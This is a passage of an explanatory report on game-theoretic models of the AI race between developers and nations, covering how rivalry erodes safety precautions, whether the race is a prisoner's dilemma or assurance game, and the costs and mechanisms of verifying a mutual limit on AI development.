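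The guns-versus-butter models also include what a country gives up to arm. Furman found that American private investment other than data centers, computers and communications equipment fell from 16.8 percent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 percent. Over the past year, spending on nonresidential construction other than data centers and power projects fell by 13 percent after adjusting for costs, and spending on factories fell by 22 percent. The buildout probably caused some of this by keeping interest rates higher than they would otherwise have been, though Furman's figures do not show how much. If so, the United States is already giving up some other investment for computing power.

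## Cutting safety to go faster

An AI developer can get ahead by buying more compute or by taking less care. It can test a system for fewer weeks, move staff from safety research to capability research, or release a system it does not fully understand. Models of this choice resemble guns-versus-butter models, except that the racers give up precaution instead of civilian goods.

A country gives up some of its own butter to buy guns, whereas a developer that skips precautions endangers both itself and its rival, as in Tan's model. Each developer therefore ignores part of the damage its haste may do. But each also has a selfish reason to be careful that a gun buyer lacks, because recklessness can destroy the prize even for the winner.

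### How much care a racer gives up

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, gave this trade-off its first formal model for AI, which a journal published in 2016. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI under these rules:

- Each team has a capability, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and a maximum *h*.
- Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
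- A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins.
- The winner's AI works with probability *s*. Otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

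Suppose A has a capability of 1.2, B has 0.9, and both know this. If *e* is 1, B has nothing to lose by dropping every precaution, which gives it a score of 0.9. A can then keep a safety of only 0.3 without falling behind, so it wins with an AI that has a 70 percent chance of causing a disaster. If *e* is 0.5, B stops cutting at a safety of 0.3, because below that it would rather let A succeed. A can then keep a safety of 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to 40 percent. Two teams with equal capability both drop every precaution unless *e* is 0.

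Now suppose that no team knows even its own capability. Cutting safety by one percentage point raises a team's chance of winning by 1/*h* points, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. The same cut adds a point to the risk of disaster whenever the team would have won anyway, which happens one time in *n* if there are *n* teams. The gain and the loss balance at

*s* = *h*/(*en*),

or at complete safety if that figure is above 1. For two teams with *h* and *e* both equal to 1, safety is 0.5.

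The table shows the chance of disaster for two teams with an enmity of 1.

| Maximum capability (*h*) | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1.5 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |

The risk falls as *h* rises because dropping every precaution adds only 1 to a team's score, which helps less when capabilities vary widely. Surprisingly, the risk rises as teams know more. A team that doesn't know even its own capability can't tell whether cutting safety would help. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks when it is weak, but a weak team wins only if its rivals are weak too. When everyone's capability is public, even a strong leader takes large risks if the second-place team is close behind.

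When enmity is lower, knowing every team's capability can reduce the danger. With *e* at 0.5 and *h* at 1, the chance of disaster is 56 percent if teams know only their own capability and 42 percent if they know everyone's. Adding teams usually makes disaster more likely. With *e* at 1 and *h* at 2, five teams face a 60 percent chance of disaster even if they don't know any team's capability, including their own, while two teams would face none.

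Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was close to the case of complete ignorance, because people knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. Developers now know much more about where they stand. But the percentages come from a very simple model, in which a team always loses a point of speed for each point of safety it adds, and no team can drop out.

### Luck, secrecy and warnings

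The highest score always wins in that model. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) allows for luck with a contest success function, which makes a win more likely but not certain for the state with the higher score. A lead helps more when the decisiveness of the race, *d*, is higher. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins 62 percent of the time if *d* is 5 and 73 percent if *d* is 10.

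In the model, two states that know they are equally capable each choose a safety level of 2/(*de*), again up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity *e* of 0.9, neither state cuts safety until *d* exceeds about 2.2. The chance of disaster is 56 percent when *d* is 5 and 78 percent when it is 10. The risk rises with *d* because cutting safety improves a state's chance of winning far more when the smallest lead is enough than when luck decides the race.

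Decisiveness probably rises as a technology gets closer. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ran from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing their fission results. Once American scientists could see that a bomb was feasible, they began to hide their findings and pressed ahead.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also qualified the earlier result about information. A state can be careful if it learns that its rival is far behind, but has a reason to cut corners if it learns that the rival is close. In a simulation with an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge of both states' capabilities was more dangerous than private knowledge only when *d* was above 6. Nobody can measure *d* in advance, which makes it hard to decide how much to disclose.

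A losing program can also cause a disaster, since it may run dangerous tests before anyone wins. Each state then gains less from its own care, so it takes less care. When enmity is 0.9 and neither state knows its own capability, each chooses only 55 percent as much safety if both states' precautions count equally as it would if only the winner's counted.

The paper's historical cases fit the theory loosely. In 1957 the Soviet Union boasted about its missiles without proving it had them. The U.S. Air Force believed it was far behind, and the country built quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's four. South Africa hid its nuclear program and set off no race. These cases show governments speeding up or holding back, but they show little about how much safety those governments gave up.

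The Manhattan Project comes closer. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and he asked for a delay for more calculations. The team found this very unlikely, but Teller and some colleagues worried until after the first test. Fear of a German bomb had driven the project. Yet Daniel Ellsberg, whom Emery-Xu and colleagues cite, noted that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after Germany was clearly going to lose, so rivalry may explain why the haste began but not why it continued.

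*Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of risky technology races, looks at when the lagging country will use a technology before learning how to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the lagging country is not very capable, that country waits until it has caught up with the leader. A weak laggard may therefore be less dangerous than a leader fears.

Rivalry can also discourage warnings. A developer that finds a dangerous capability in its own model can alert the people who would have to defend against it, but competitors can infer from the alert that the developer has made progress. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) found that such a warning can lead a rival to bring forward its next investment, even though the warning proves the danger is real. The most advanced developers lose most from this, so they withhold more reports. Paying developers to report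 produces more warnings, but each warning is then more likely to speed up a rival. Adding a confidential channel alongside public warnings can greatly reduce rivals' reaction.

### Four payoffs

A developer can reduce its risks by taking more care or by slowing down. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that each choose whether to pause their capability research or race. Safety research continues during a pause.

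A country values survival at *Y* = 1 and sole control of advanced AI at another *Z* = 4. If both countries pause or both race, each expects half of that control. Developing AI lowers a country's payoff by *c* = 0.8, and waiting lowers it by *w* = 0.2. The chance of a catastrophe that wipes out both *Y* and *Z* is *p*<sub>0</sub> = 10 percent if neither races, *p*<sub>1</sub> = 20 percent if one does and *p*<sub>2</sub> = 40 percent if both do.

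| What a country does | Payoff | Baseline value |
|---|---|---|
| Pauses along with its rival | (1 − *p*<sub>0</sub>)(*Y* + *Z*/2) − *w* | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5 |
| Races alone | (1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)(*Y* + *Z*) − *c* | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2 |
| Races against a racing rival | (1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)(*Y* + *Z*/2) − *c* | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0 |
| Pauses alone | (1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)*Y* − *w* | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6 |

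These numbers make a prisoner's dilemma. A country that races gets 3.2 instead of 2.5 if its rival pauses, and 1.0 instead of 0.6 if its rival races. Both countries therefore race and get 1.0 each, although both would prefer the 2.5 they would get if they both paused.

Mutual restraint is worth 1.5 more to each country than a mutual race. Of that, 0.9 comes from a lower risk of catastrophe (a drop of 30 percentage points, multiplied by a loss of 3) and 0.6 from money saved. An ordinary arms agreement would only save money.

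If the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent whatever anyone does, the game becomes guns versus butter again. Each country then gains only 0.6 from mutual restraint, and racing alone would gain it a further 1.2. Gan's baseline risks more than double the gain from mutual restraint and cut the further gain from racing alone to 0.7.

If the danger is great enough, a country is no longer tempted to race while its rival pauses. Racing alone is worth (1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) × 5 − 0.8, which falls to 2.5, the value of pausing together, when *p*<sub>1</sub> reaches 34 percent. Above that, a country that trusts its rival to pause would rather pause too. But a country that expects its rival to race still does better by racing, because at 34 percent pausing alone is worth only 0.46. The prisoner's dilemma has become an assurance game, in which each side wants to pause if it is confident that the other will.

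The required confidence depends on the danger. For simplicity, the next table assumes that catastrophe is equally likely whether one country races or both do. Pausing together is always worth 2.5.

| Chance of catastrophe if anyone races | Race alone | Both race | Pause alone | Confidence in the rival needed to pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.2 | 1.6 | 0.6 | No confidence is enough |
| 34% | 2.5 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 100% |
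| 40% | 2.2 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 67% |
| 50% | 1.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 33% |
| 60% | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 13% |
| 70% | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | None |

A danger just above the threshold does little to encourage restraint, since each side would have to be almost certain that the other would hold back. If the danger is 70 percent, racing is no longer worthwhile even against a rival that races. But then neither side can believably threaten to resume racing if the other cheats, and that threat supports the monitored agreements that Gan goes on to study.

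A more valuable prize raises the threshold. If sole control were worth 9 instead of 4, a country would gain by racing alone until *p*<sub>1</sub> reached about 45 percent. But with the other baseline numbers unchanged, the threshold cannot exceed 55 percent however large the prize, because a country that pauses along with its rival already expects half the prize. Gan chose all the values for illustration, and the values of survival and control are not based on evidence.

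*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper, examines how much of the danger comes from speed alone. It holds safety effort fixed and lets competing labs choose how much of their compute to devote to capability research. In its baseline, removing the contest for the prize closes more than 90 percent of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and coordinated labs. Without that contest, labs that neglect harm to each other would still go too fast, but not nearly as fast as when racing for the prize. The size of this effect depends on Gan's choice to fit the model so that racing labs put half their compute into research.

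### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

People who think restraint is hopeless often call the AI race a prisoner's dilemma. If they are right and each side chooses only once, reassuring a rival is useless. But the race is a prisoner's dilemma only if a side does better by racing when its rival shows restraint, and models of the race differ on whether this is so.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), published by the research organization RAND, models two countries racing to develop AI that could replace people in most or all economic and military work. In the model, exactly one of them will develop it first. Each chooses a normal pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety. If either accelerates, both suffer a shared harm *H*.

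Suppose being first is worth 100 and being second is worth 40. Two countries at the same pace have equal chances, so a shared normal pace is worth 70 to each. A country that accelerates alone comes first 70 percent of the time, and the extra 20 percentage points are worth 0.2 × (100 − 40) = 12. Accelerating alone is therefore worth 82 minus the harm, *H*. If *H* is 10, that comes to 72, and the race is a prisoner's dilemma. If *H* is 20, it comes to 62, so neither country gains by accelerating while the other keeps to a normal pace. A mutual race is also stable in this case, because once one country accelerates, the other suffers the harm whether or not it accelerates too.

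Abraham and colleagues then let the countries choose again each period until someone succeeds, so what they earn in the meantime also matters. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of success in each period, and each country commits to one pace from the start. If the normal pace earns about 0.2 more per period, the dilemma disappears even when *H* is 10. If acceleration earns 1 more per period, *H* has to exceed 21 instead of 12 before restraint is stable. AI companies already earn large revenues from better models, so the second case seems more likely.

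An argument from August 2026 rejects the label by starting from a different idea of restraint. If both sides hold back, nobody builds superintelligence and each side gets zero. If one side builds it, that side either wins something worth *V* or causes a catastrophe that costs everyone *L*. Racing alone then pays only if the chance of catastrophe is below

*V*/(*V* + *L*).

If catastrophe is as bad as victory is good, the threshold is 50 percent. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good, the threshold is 10 percent, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 percent. The formula does not include how bad losing the race would be, because a side whose rival has stopped cannot lose, but fear of losing still matters if the rival might not stop.

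In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (May 2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues argued that a moratorium on superintelligence could serve each country's own interests. In their model, a country that races accepts a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, while one that pauses accepts none. They based the 15 percent on surveys in which 38 to 51 percent of researchers put the chance of a disaster on this scale at 10 percent or more.

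The result depends on how costly catastrophe is compared with the value of a safe win. For two equal rivals in a winner-takes-all race with little technological uncertainty, their formulas give the following:

- If catastrophe costs less than 1.6 times the value of a safe win, both race.
- Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, each will pause if it trusts the other to.
- Above 8.9 times, each will pause whatever the other does.

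A lead can undermine mutual restraint. Suppose a catastrophe is three times as bad as a safe win is good, and one country would win 90 percent of the time if both took the same care. The leader pauses whatever its rival does, but the laggard races because cutting corners is its best chance of overtaking. If the two were evenly matched and faced the same danger, they could trust each other to pause.

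In this model, superintelligence still arrives when both countries pause, and one of them wins with no risk, so a pause looks much more attractive than a ban would. If nobody could win during a moratorium, the first threshold would rise from 1.6 to 5.7, the same value as in the August argument for a 15 percent risk. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from the models' different definitions of restraint.

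| | What happens if both hold back | When racing alone stops paying |
|---|---|---|
| Gan | Both pause, and each expects half the control | A lone racer's risk of catastrophe reaches 34 percent |
| Abraham and colleagues | Both continue at a normal pace | The shared harm exceeds the value of better odds of being first |
| August 2026 argument | Nobody builds superintelligence | The risk exceeds *V*/(*V* + *L*) |
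| Roussel and colleagues | One side still wins, safely | At a 15 percent risk, catastrophe costs 1.6 times the value of a safe win |

All four allow the race to be either kind of game, depending on how dangerous racing is and how much the winner gains. The critics are right that nobody can assume the race is a prisoner's dilemma. But they have less reason for optimism than the word "assurance" suggests, because each side chooses based on its own belief about the danger. Suppose, in Gan's game, that A puts the risk of any race at 50 percent and B puts it at 20 percent. B will race whatever A does. A can foresee this and will race too, because it prefers 0.7 to 0.3.

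Roussel and colleagues think leaders' fear of losing control has grown since 2023, citing expert statements, opinion polls and new government safety institutes. This evidence suggests growing concern, but it does not show how any government would weigh a catastrophe against the chance to win.

More rivals also make assurance harder. A developer might need to be 67 percent sure that nobody else will race. If it has four rivals and each independently has a 90 percent chance of holding back, the chance that all four do is only 66 percent.

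### Have rivals cut safety because of each other?

The models explain why rivalry could lead developers to take less care. Showing that this has happened would require evidence that developers took less care and that competition was the reason.

Some staff and outside experts say AI companies have already cut back on safety. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI employees thought the company had failed the first test of its promise to make its AI safe. CNBC reported in May 2025 that, according to experts, Silicon Valley was putting products ahead of safety and research. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) cites both reports and concludes that competition is driving a race to the bottom.

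The reports don't fully support that conclusion. They are evidence that employees, who are well placed to notice, saw safety losing out. But CNBC blamed profits in its headline, and even a company with no rivals wants to make money sooner. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's charter, in which the company worries about development "becoming a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". OpenAI therefore understood the incentive that rivals create, but this does not prove that it later gave in to it.

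Developers might check their systems less even without rivals. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argued in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that the cost of automating work is falling quickly, while the cost of verifying that work depends on scarce human time. Companies then gain by deploying systems that nobody has properly checked, because outsiders bear much of the risk. Competition adds to this incentive.

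Testing times and safety budgets can be misleading measures of whether a company has become less careful. A company that halves its testing period may be testing less thoroughly, or it may have automated tests that used to take weeks. Safety's share of resources can also mislead, because total resources may be growing. The scenario behind Gan's calculations assumes that a lab at full speed puts 50 percent of its compute into capability research and 5 percent into safety, and that total compute doubles every six months. If safety's share fell from 5 to 3 percent over a year in which compute quadrupled, safety would still get 2.4 times as much compute as before. Whether that is enough depends on how much more dangerous the models have become.

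Comparing similar releases by the same developer, with and without pressure from a close rival, would provide better evidence. If testing were consistently shorter when a competitor was about to launch, rivalry would be the likely cause. But few releases are similar enough to compare, and the most capable models, which need the most testing, may also face the most competition.

An experiment can control the conditions but loses some realism. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) analyzed the choices of 338 people who played a race game in pairs. In each round a player chose Safe development, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. Each Unsafe choice also raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to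 a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20 percent chance of ending it.

Both predictions the researchers had registered in advance failed. Players chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90 percent as when it was 60 percent, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. Later analysis found that a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were nearly twice as high when their opponent had just chosen it. Players who began with Unsafe also tended to choose it more often later.

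The effect in the paper's title is weaker. Players who were behind chose Unsafe more often, but the statistical significance of this difference depended on whether the analysis included each player's first choice. The estimated effect was also reversed for players who had just chosen Unsafe. The researchers found these patterns only after their predictions had failed, so another experiment would have to confirm them.

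Even then, the experiment would not show that competition reduces care, because it had no comparison group of players without a rival. The setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt the rival too. People might take more care if their recklessness could ruin someone else, or less if they expected their rival to ruin them anyway.

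## What it costs to verify a mutual limit on AI

A country that can catch a rival cheating in time to respond does not need to trust the rival's promises. Two countries that would both gain from slowing AI development could therefore agree on a limit and let each other check compliance. Governments have seldom done this with weapons, even though inspectors cost much less than weapons.

### Why states refuse inspections

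Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states often avoid agreements because inspectors would see more than they need to verify compliance. Someone who checks a military base for banned missiles, for example, also learns how to attack the base. Coe and Vaynman reject the usual explanation, that states cannot see what their rivals are building, because a state can always prove it is keeping an agreement by letting inspectors go anywhere at any time.

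In the model, one state can arm in secret and the other can inspect it. Inspections must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather attack using what it has learned.

These requirements can conflict, as a made-up example shows. Suppose the inspected state is 10 units better off if the agreement lasts than if it collapses. A secret attempt to arm lowers its payoff by 1 unit and has a 10 percent chance of succeeding in each period, and success would leave it 40 units better off than a collapse would. The state will then keep its word if inspectors have at least a 22 percent chance per period of noticing an unfinished attempt. If the chance of success is 20 percent, inspectors need about a 63 percent chance of noticing.

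Suppose also that the agreement is worth 30 to the inspecting state and an attack is worth 25, plus 1 for every ten percentage points of detection, because better inspections expose more weaknesses. The other state can then safely allow detection of up to 50 percent. Any level between 22 and 50 percent works if arming is slow, but if it is fast, the inspectors need 63 percent, so no agreement is possible even though both states would prefer one.

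Coe and Vaynman proved that if inspections exposed no weaknesses, an agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. The two sides could then allow perfect inspection, which would give a cheater no head start. Neither would be in more danger than without an agreement, and both would save the cost of arming.

A state can sometimes check a rival's compliance without inspections. The naval treaties between the world wars limited battleships, which took years to build, usually in the open where spies could count them. The same governments failed to limit aircraft, because factories could switch quickly from civilian to military planes and only intrusive inspections would have shown which they were making. Britain resisted such inspections partly to hide how low its stocks of war material had fallen. AI resembles both cases, because a large data center is at least as hard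 to hide as a battleship, but the same chips can be used to run models for customers or to train a banned one.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which eliminated a class of American and Soviet missiles, is probably the best case for negotiators of an AI limit to study. These missiles traveled on mobile launchers that satellites could miss, so the treaty needed inspections. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed letting inspectors go anywhere at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realized they could not accept their own proposal either, because it would have opened their most sensitive factories to Soviet spies.

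In the second round, the United States proposed inspecting a single production plant. It also devised a sensor that could show whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing details of other missiles. Both sides accepted that some cheating might go unnoticed. Soviet leaders had meanwhile decided that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. This fits the theory, though they may also have judged the risks small because they already wanted a treaty.

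The trade-off also changes Coe's earlier account of the Iraq War, which left open why Iraq had not let inspectors look anywhere. Coe and Vaynman's explanation was that inspectors wanted access to the palaces where Saddam Hussein lived and to the office that ran his personal security, while the United States was supporting plots to overthrow him. If inspections had not endangered him, they argued, Iraq would have accepted them in full and the war would not have happened.

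### How much monitoring would deter a breakout

Coe and Vaynman treated the budget cost of inspections as negligible. In Gan's game about an AI pause, by contrast, monitoring uses resources but admitting inspectors reveals no secrets. The game uses the baseline payoffs from Gan's prisoner's dilemma, in which a shared pause is worth 2.5 to each country.

The two countries first agree on how closely to monitor each other. Each then decides whether to keep the pause or secretly break it. If one breaks it, the other has a limited time, called the response window, to detect the breakout and respond before it becomes decisive. If the victim finds out in time, it restarts its own program and the cheater gets only 1.0, the same as in an open race. If it doesn't, the cheater gets 3.2.

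If cheating is detected in time with probability *q*, its expected value is 3.2 − 2.2*q*. This falls to 2.5, the value of keeping the pause, when *q* is 32 percent. Such a low chance is enough to remove the incentive to cheat because a cheater gains only 0.7 by succeeding but loses 1.5 if caught.

Monitoring does not detect cheating on a schedule. In the game it produces a finding at random, at an average rate of *m* per month, so the chance of at least one finding within a window of *w* months is 1 − e<sup>−*mw*</sup>. For this to reach 32 percent,

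*m* ≥ 0.383/*w*.

With a 12-month window, monitoring (*m*) must be at least 0.032, or one finding every 31 months on average.

The upper bound on *m* is 1.5/27, or about 0.056, which means one finding every 18 months on average. Each country spends 27*m* on monitoring and gains 1.5 from a mutual pause, so neither will accept a higher *m*. Monitoring can satisfy both bounds only if the response window is at least 6.9 months. With a 12-month window, the cheapest adequate monitoring costs each country 0.86 and leaves it with 1.64, compared with 1.0 from a race.

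### Why the agreement has a clock

The window depends on how fast the trailing country could catch up. In Gan's baseline, that country starts six months behind but needs 12 months to reach a leader that has stopped. At first, 81 percent of its progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader. As the gap closes, it has less left to copy and has to rely on its own slower research.

Companies keep adding compute during the pause, so a follower that breaks the pause later has more chips. It is still the same distance behind the leader, but it can catch up faster.

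| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Average months to a finding, to deter cheating | Value of the pause after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 31 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 27 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 22 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 19 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 15 | 0.70 |

At month 18.9 the pause is worth no more than a race. Closer monitoring could still deter cheating after that, but neither country would pay for it. In the wars Powell studied, the problem was one side's growing strength. Here the danger grows while the gap between the countries' AI systems stays the same, so a government that watched only the gap would miss it.

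A fixed inspection schedule has the same weakness. If inspectors take ten months to discover a breakout, that is fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year into it. The next table shows how other changes affect the last month in which the agreement can hold.

| Change from the baseline | Last month the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
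| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never holds |

The game's range ends at 31.8 months. At that point, a cheater could not catch up before the leader restarted on schedule at the end of the planned 36-month pause.

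Matched safety research makes the pause itself safer. In Gan's simulations, it cuts the risk of catastrophe under a 36-month pause by about a third, from 2.3 to 1.6 percent. The same proportional cut would lower the 10 percent risk assumed in the game to 6.8 percent. That raises the value of a mutual pause from 2.5 to 2.6, so each country has more to lose by cheating and can spend more on monitoring. But inspectors would also have to check the safety research. If that raised the cost of monitoring by more than 27 percent, the extra months would disappear.

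Rivals with similar compute have less time to respond. A follower that is still six months behind but has as much compute as the leader needs only 4.4 months to catch up, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. If monitoring cost half as much, the two countries could at least begin an agreement.

### How far to trust the dates

The dates depend on payoffs and risks that Gan chose for illustration, and raising or lowering the assumed risks of catastrophe can shorten the agreement. In Gan's simulations, a race carries an 80 percent risk of catastrophe. If governments believed that figure, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart, so its threat to punish a cheater would not be believable until after about six months of safety research. The agreement could then hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If a race carried a 28 percent risk instead, a pause would be worth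 so little that the agreement could hold for only the first few days.

The 32 percent result also leaves a country that breaks out with a 68 percent chance of success. That doesn't matter if the rival's payoffs are as the game assumes, because the rival won't try. But a government that is unsure of those payoffs may want to lower that chance. With a 12-month window, lowering it to 50 percent would cost 1.56, slightly more than a country gains from the pause, and lowering it to 10 percent would cost about 5.2.

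Gan counts a breakout as decisive once the follower passes the leader's frozen AI. In the simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day passes the leader, but the leader restarts after 36 months and still reaches the most advanced level first. The game therefore applies only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because a country could use it for an attack. Every inspection finding in the game is also true and public, while real inspectors would sometimes have to argue over ambiguous evidence.

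The calculation so far omits Coe and Vaynman's main concern, which is that inspections reveal secrets. Suppose each country lost 0.2 by revealing secrets to inspectors, whatever it did afterward. The most it would pay for monitoring would fall from 1.5 to 1.3, and the agreement would fail between months 14 and 15 instead of at month 18.9. A loss of about 0.64 would rule out the agreement from the start. These figures still leave out their worst case, in which the secrets tempt the inspecting side to attack.

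### Declared data centers

The most detailed proposal for a verified limit is Plan A, which a group of forecasters released in July 2026. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends the plan rather than predicting it. The United States and China would agree in 2029 to slow AI development, pause it in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and restart it in 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) quoted the plan's call for a "verified slowdown", which would stretch development that might otherwise take one year over perhaps a decade.

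Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains how the two governments would check on each other. They would jointly control the supply of new chips, which only a few companies can design and a few factories can make. They would trace existing chips through sales records and the power use of large data centers, and the forecasters expect this to locate 98.5 percent of them. All these chips would then move to licensed sites open to the other country's auditors. The forecasters think the equipment to monitor what the chips are doing would take one or two years to develop.

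A country might still hide the other 1.5 percent. The forecasters estimate that a secret project of that size would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Gan's equations, in which research speed rises with the square root of research compute, give a similar answer. A hidden program with no customers could put all of its compute, instead of half, into research, but without new chips it would still need about eight years to match what the whole country could do in 12 months. The agreement between the two estimates is not very strong evidence, because Gan took several inputs from the forecasters. Better algorithms would let the hidden chips do more each year.

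Counting chips does less to prevent an open breakout, in which a country expels the auditors and takes over its own declared data centers. The rival would know at once, but would still have to respond in time. Suppose the two countries are equal, and a breakout becomes decisive once it has produced as much progress as the first 12 months of a full-speed race. Gan calculates that a country would need 7 months to get that far if it broke out one year into a pause, and 3.9 months if it broke out after two years. Plan A makes this problem harder, because it deliberately lets other countries catch up with the leader.

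In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, acknowledged that compute growth makes a collapse of the deal more dangerous, because countries might then race with ten or even a hundred times as much compute as before. Plan A would therefore destroy the data centers built since the deal. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes two ways to do this. Each country could hold a kill switch for the other's new data centers, or each could build its new data centers in a third country, where the rival could destroy them without bloodshed. In the second case, American data centers would be in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada.

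Kill switches would lengthen the response window but seriously weaken security. A government that worries about inspectors seeing its military bases will hardly be comfortable with a rival that can switch off much of its economy. The switches would also be an obvious target for hackers.

The monetary cost looks small. Kokotajlo estimated that the first verification equipment would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the price of each new data center. In Gan's baseline, by contrast, monitoring costs a country 0.86 at the start of the pause, more than the 0.8 it would spend on developing AI. If Kokotajlo is roughly right, neither country would refuse an agreement because of the monitoring bill. The loss of security would then be the main concern, as Coe and Vaynman thought. However, Kokotajlo is promoting the plan, and put the chance of anything like it happening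 at 5 to 20 percent.

### What inspectors could check now

*Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a United Nations brief by scientific advisers, recommends compute as one of the most promising things to verify, partly because nobody can build the most advanced AI without it. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), physical inspections to locate chips could begin as soon as governments let inspectors in.

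Even when inspectors know where the chips are, they still have to find out how the chips are being used. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes limiting the number of calculations used to train a model and checking how owners use their chips. It would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer. That ban would be harder to verify because researchers can exchange ideas without a large data center.

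One way to check a chip's work is to record the data going in and out, then repeat a sample of the work on trusted machines to see whether the results match. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the engineering firm Amodo describes a pilot of this method that it is building on one rack of Nvidia chips. To verify a treaty, the method would have to work across data centers with hundreds of thousands of chips, even if governments tried to fool it.

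Cryptography could in theory replace much of this. A developer could use a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else, to prove that it had kept to a limit without exposing its model. But Ammann and Dalrymple, in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware Based Verification*, called such methods "egregiously expensive" for AI and argued for building verification into the chips.

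### Guarantees built into chips

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee would put a second processor next to each AI chip, inside a case designed to resist tampering. The second processor could report what the chip had done or stop it from breaking agreed rules. Like the sensor at the missile plant, it could confirm that a country was complying without revealing much else.

In *Part III* of a series on this idea, Aarne and Petrie (2025) considered how rivals could trust the same device. Each side could supply its own processor, and the chip would lock if the processors' outputs differed. A back door in one processor would then be useless without a matching one in the other. The duplicate parts might raise the cost of the security hardware from 5 percent of the chip's cost to 10 percent, which Aarne and Petrie thought buyers could afford.

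Inspectors would also have to watch the factories and take some finished devices apart. Examining one in every thousand would give them a 63 percent chance of finding a compromised device if there were 1,000 of them, but only about a 10 percent chance if there were 100. Training a forbidden model would take many compromised chips, but stealing an existing model from a protected data center might take only one.

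Manufacturers already put security processors on some chips, but Aarne and Petrie warned that commercial designs would often be too weak for a treaty between rival states. The full system is still a proposal. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists protection against attacks by governments, privacy for chip owners, cost and lead time among the unsolved problems. Chips without the device would also remain in use for years, so inspectors would still have to count them.

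### How a leader could show restraint

Monitoring can show a country what its rival is doing now, but not how the rival will behave after winning the race. Fear of that behavior may be a reason to attack first. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) asked how the United States could reassure rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They doubted that AI would necessarily give any country such power, but a rival's fear could be dangerous even if it was mistaken.

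Spending money up front would do little to show rivals that a leader means no harm. Suppose avoiding an attack is worth 20 to a leader that means no harm and 100 to one that plans to dominate its rivals later. The second leader would match any payment the first was willing to make, so rivals could not tell from the payment which kind of leader they faced.

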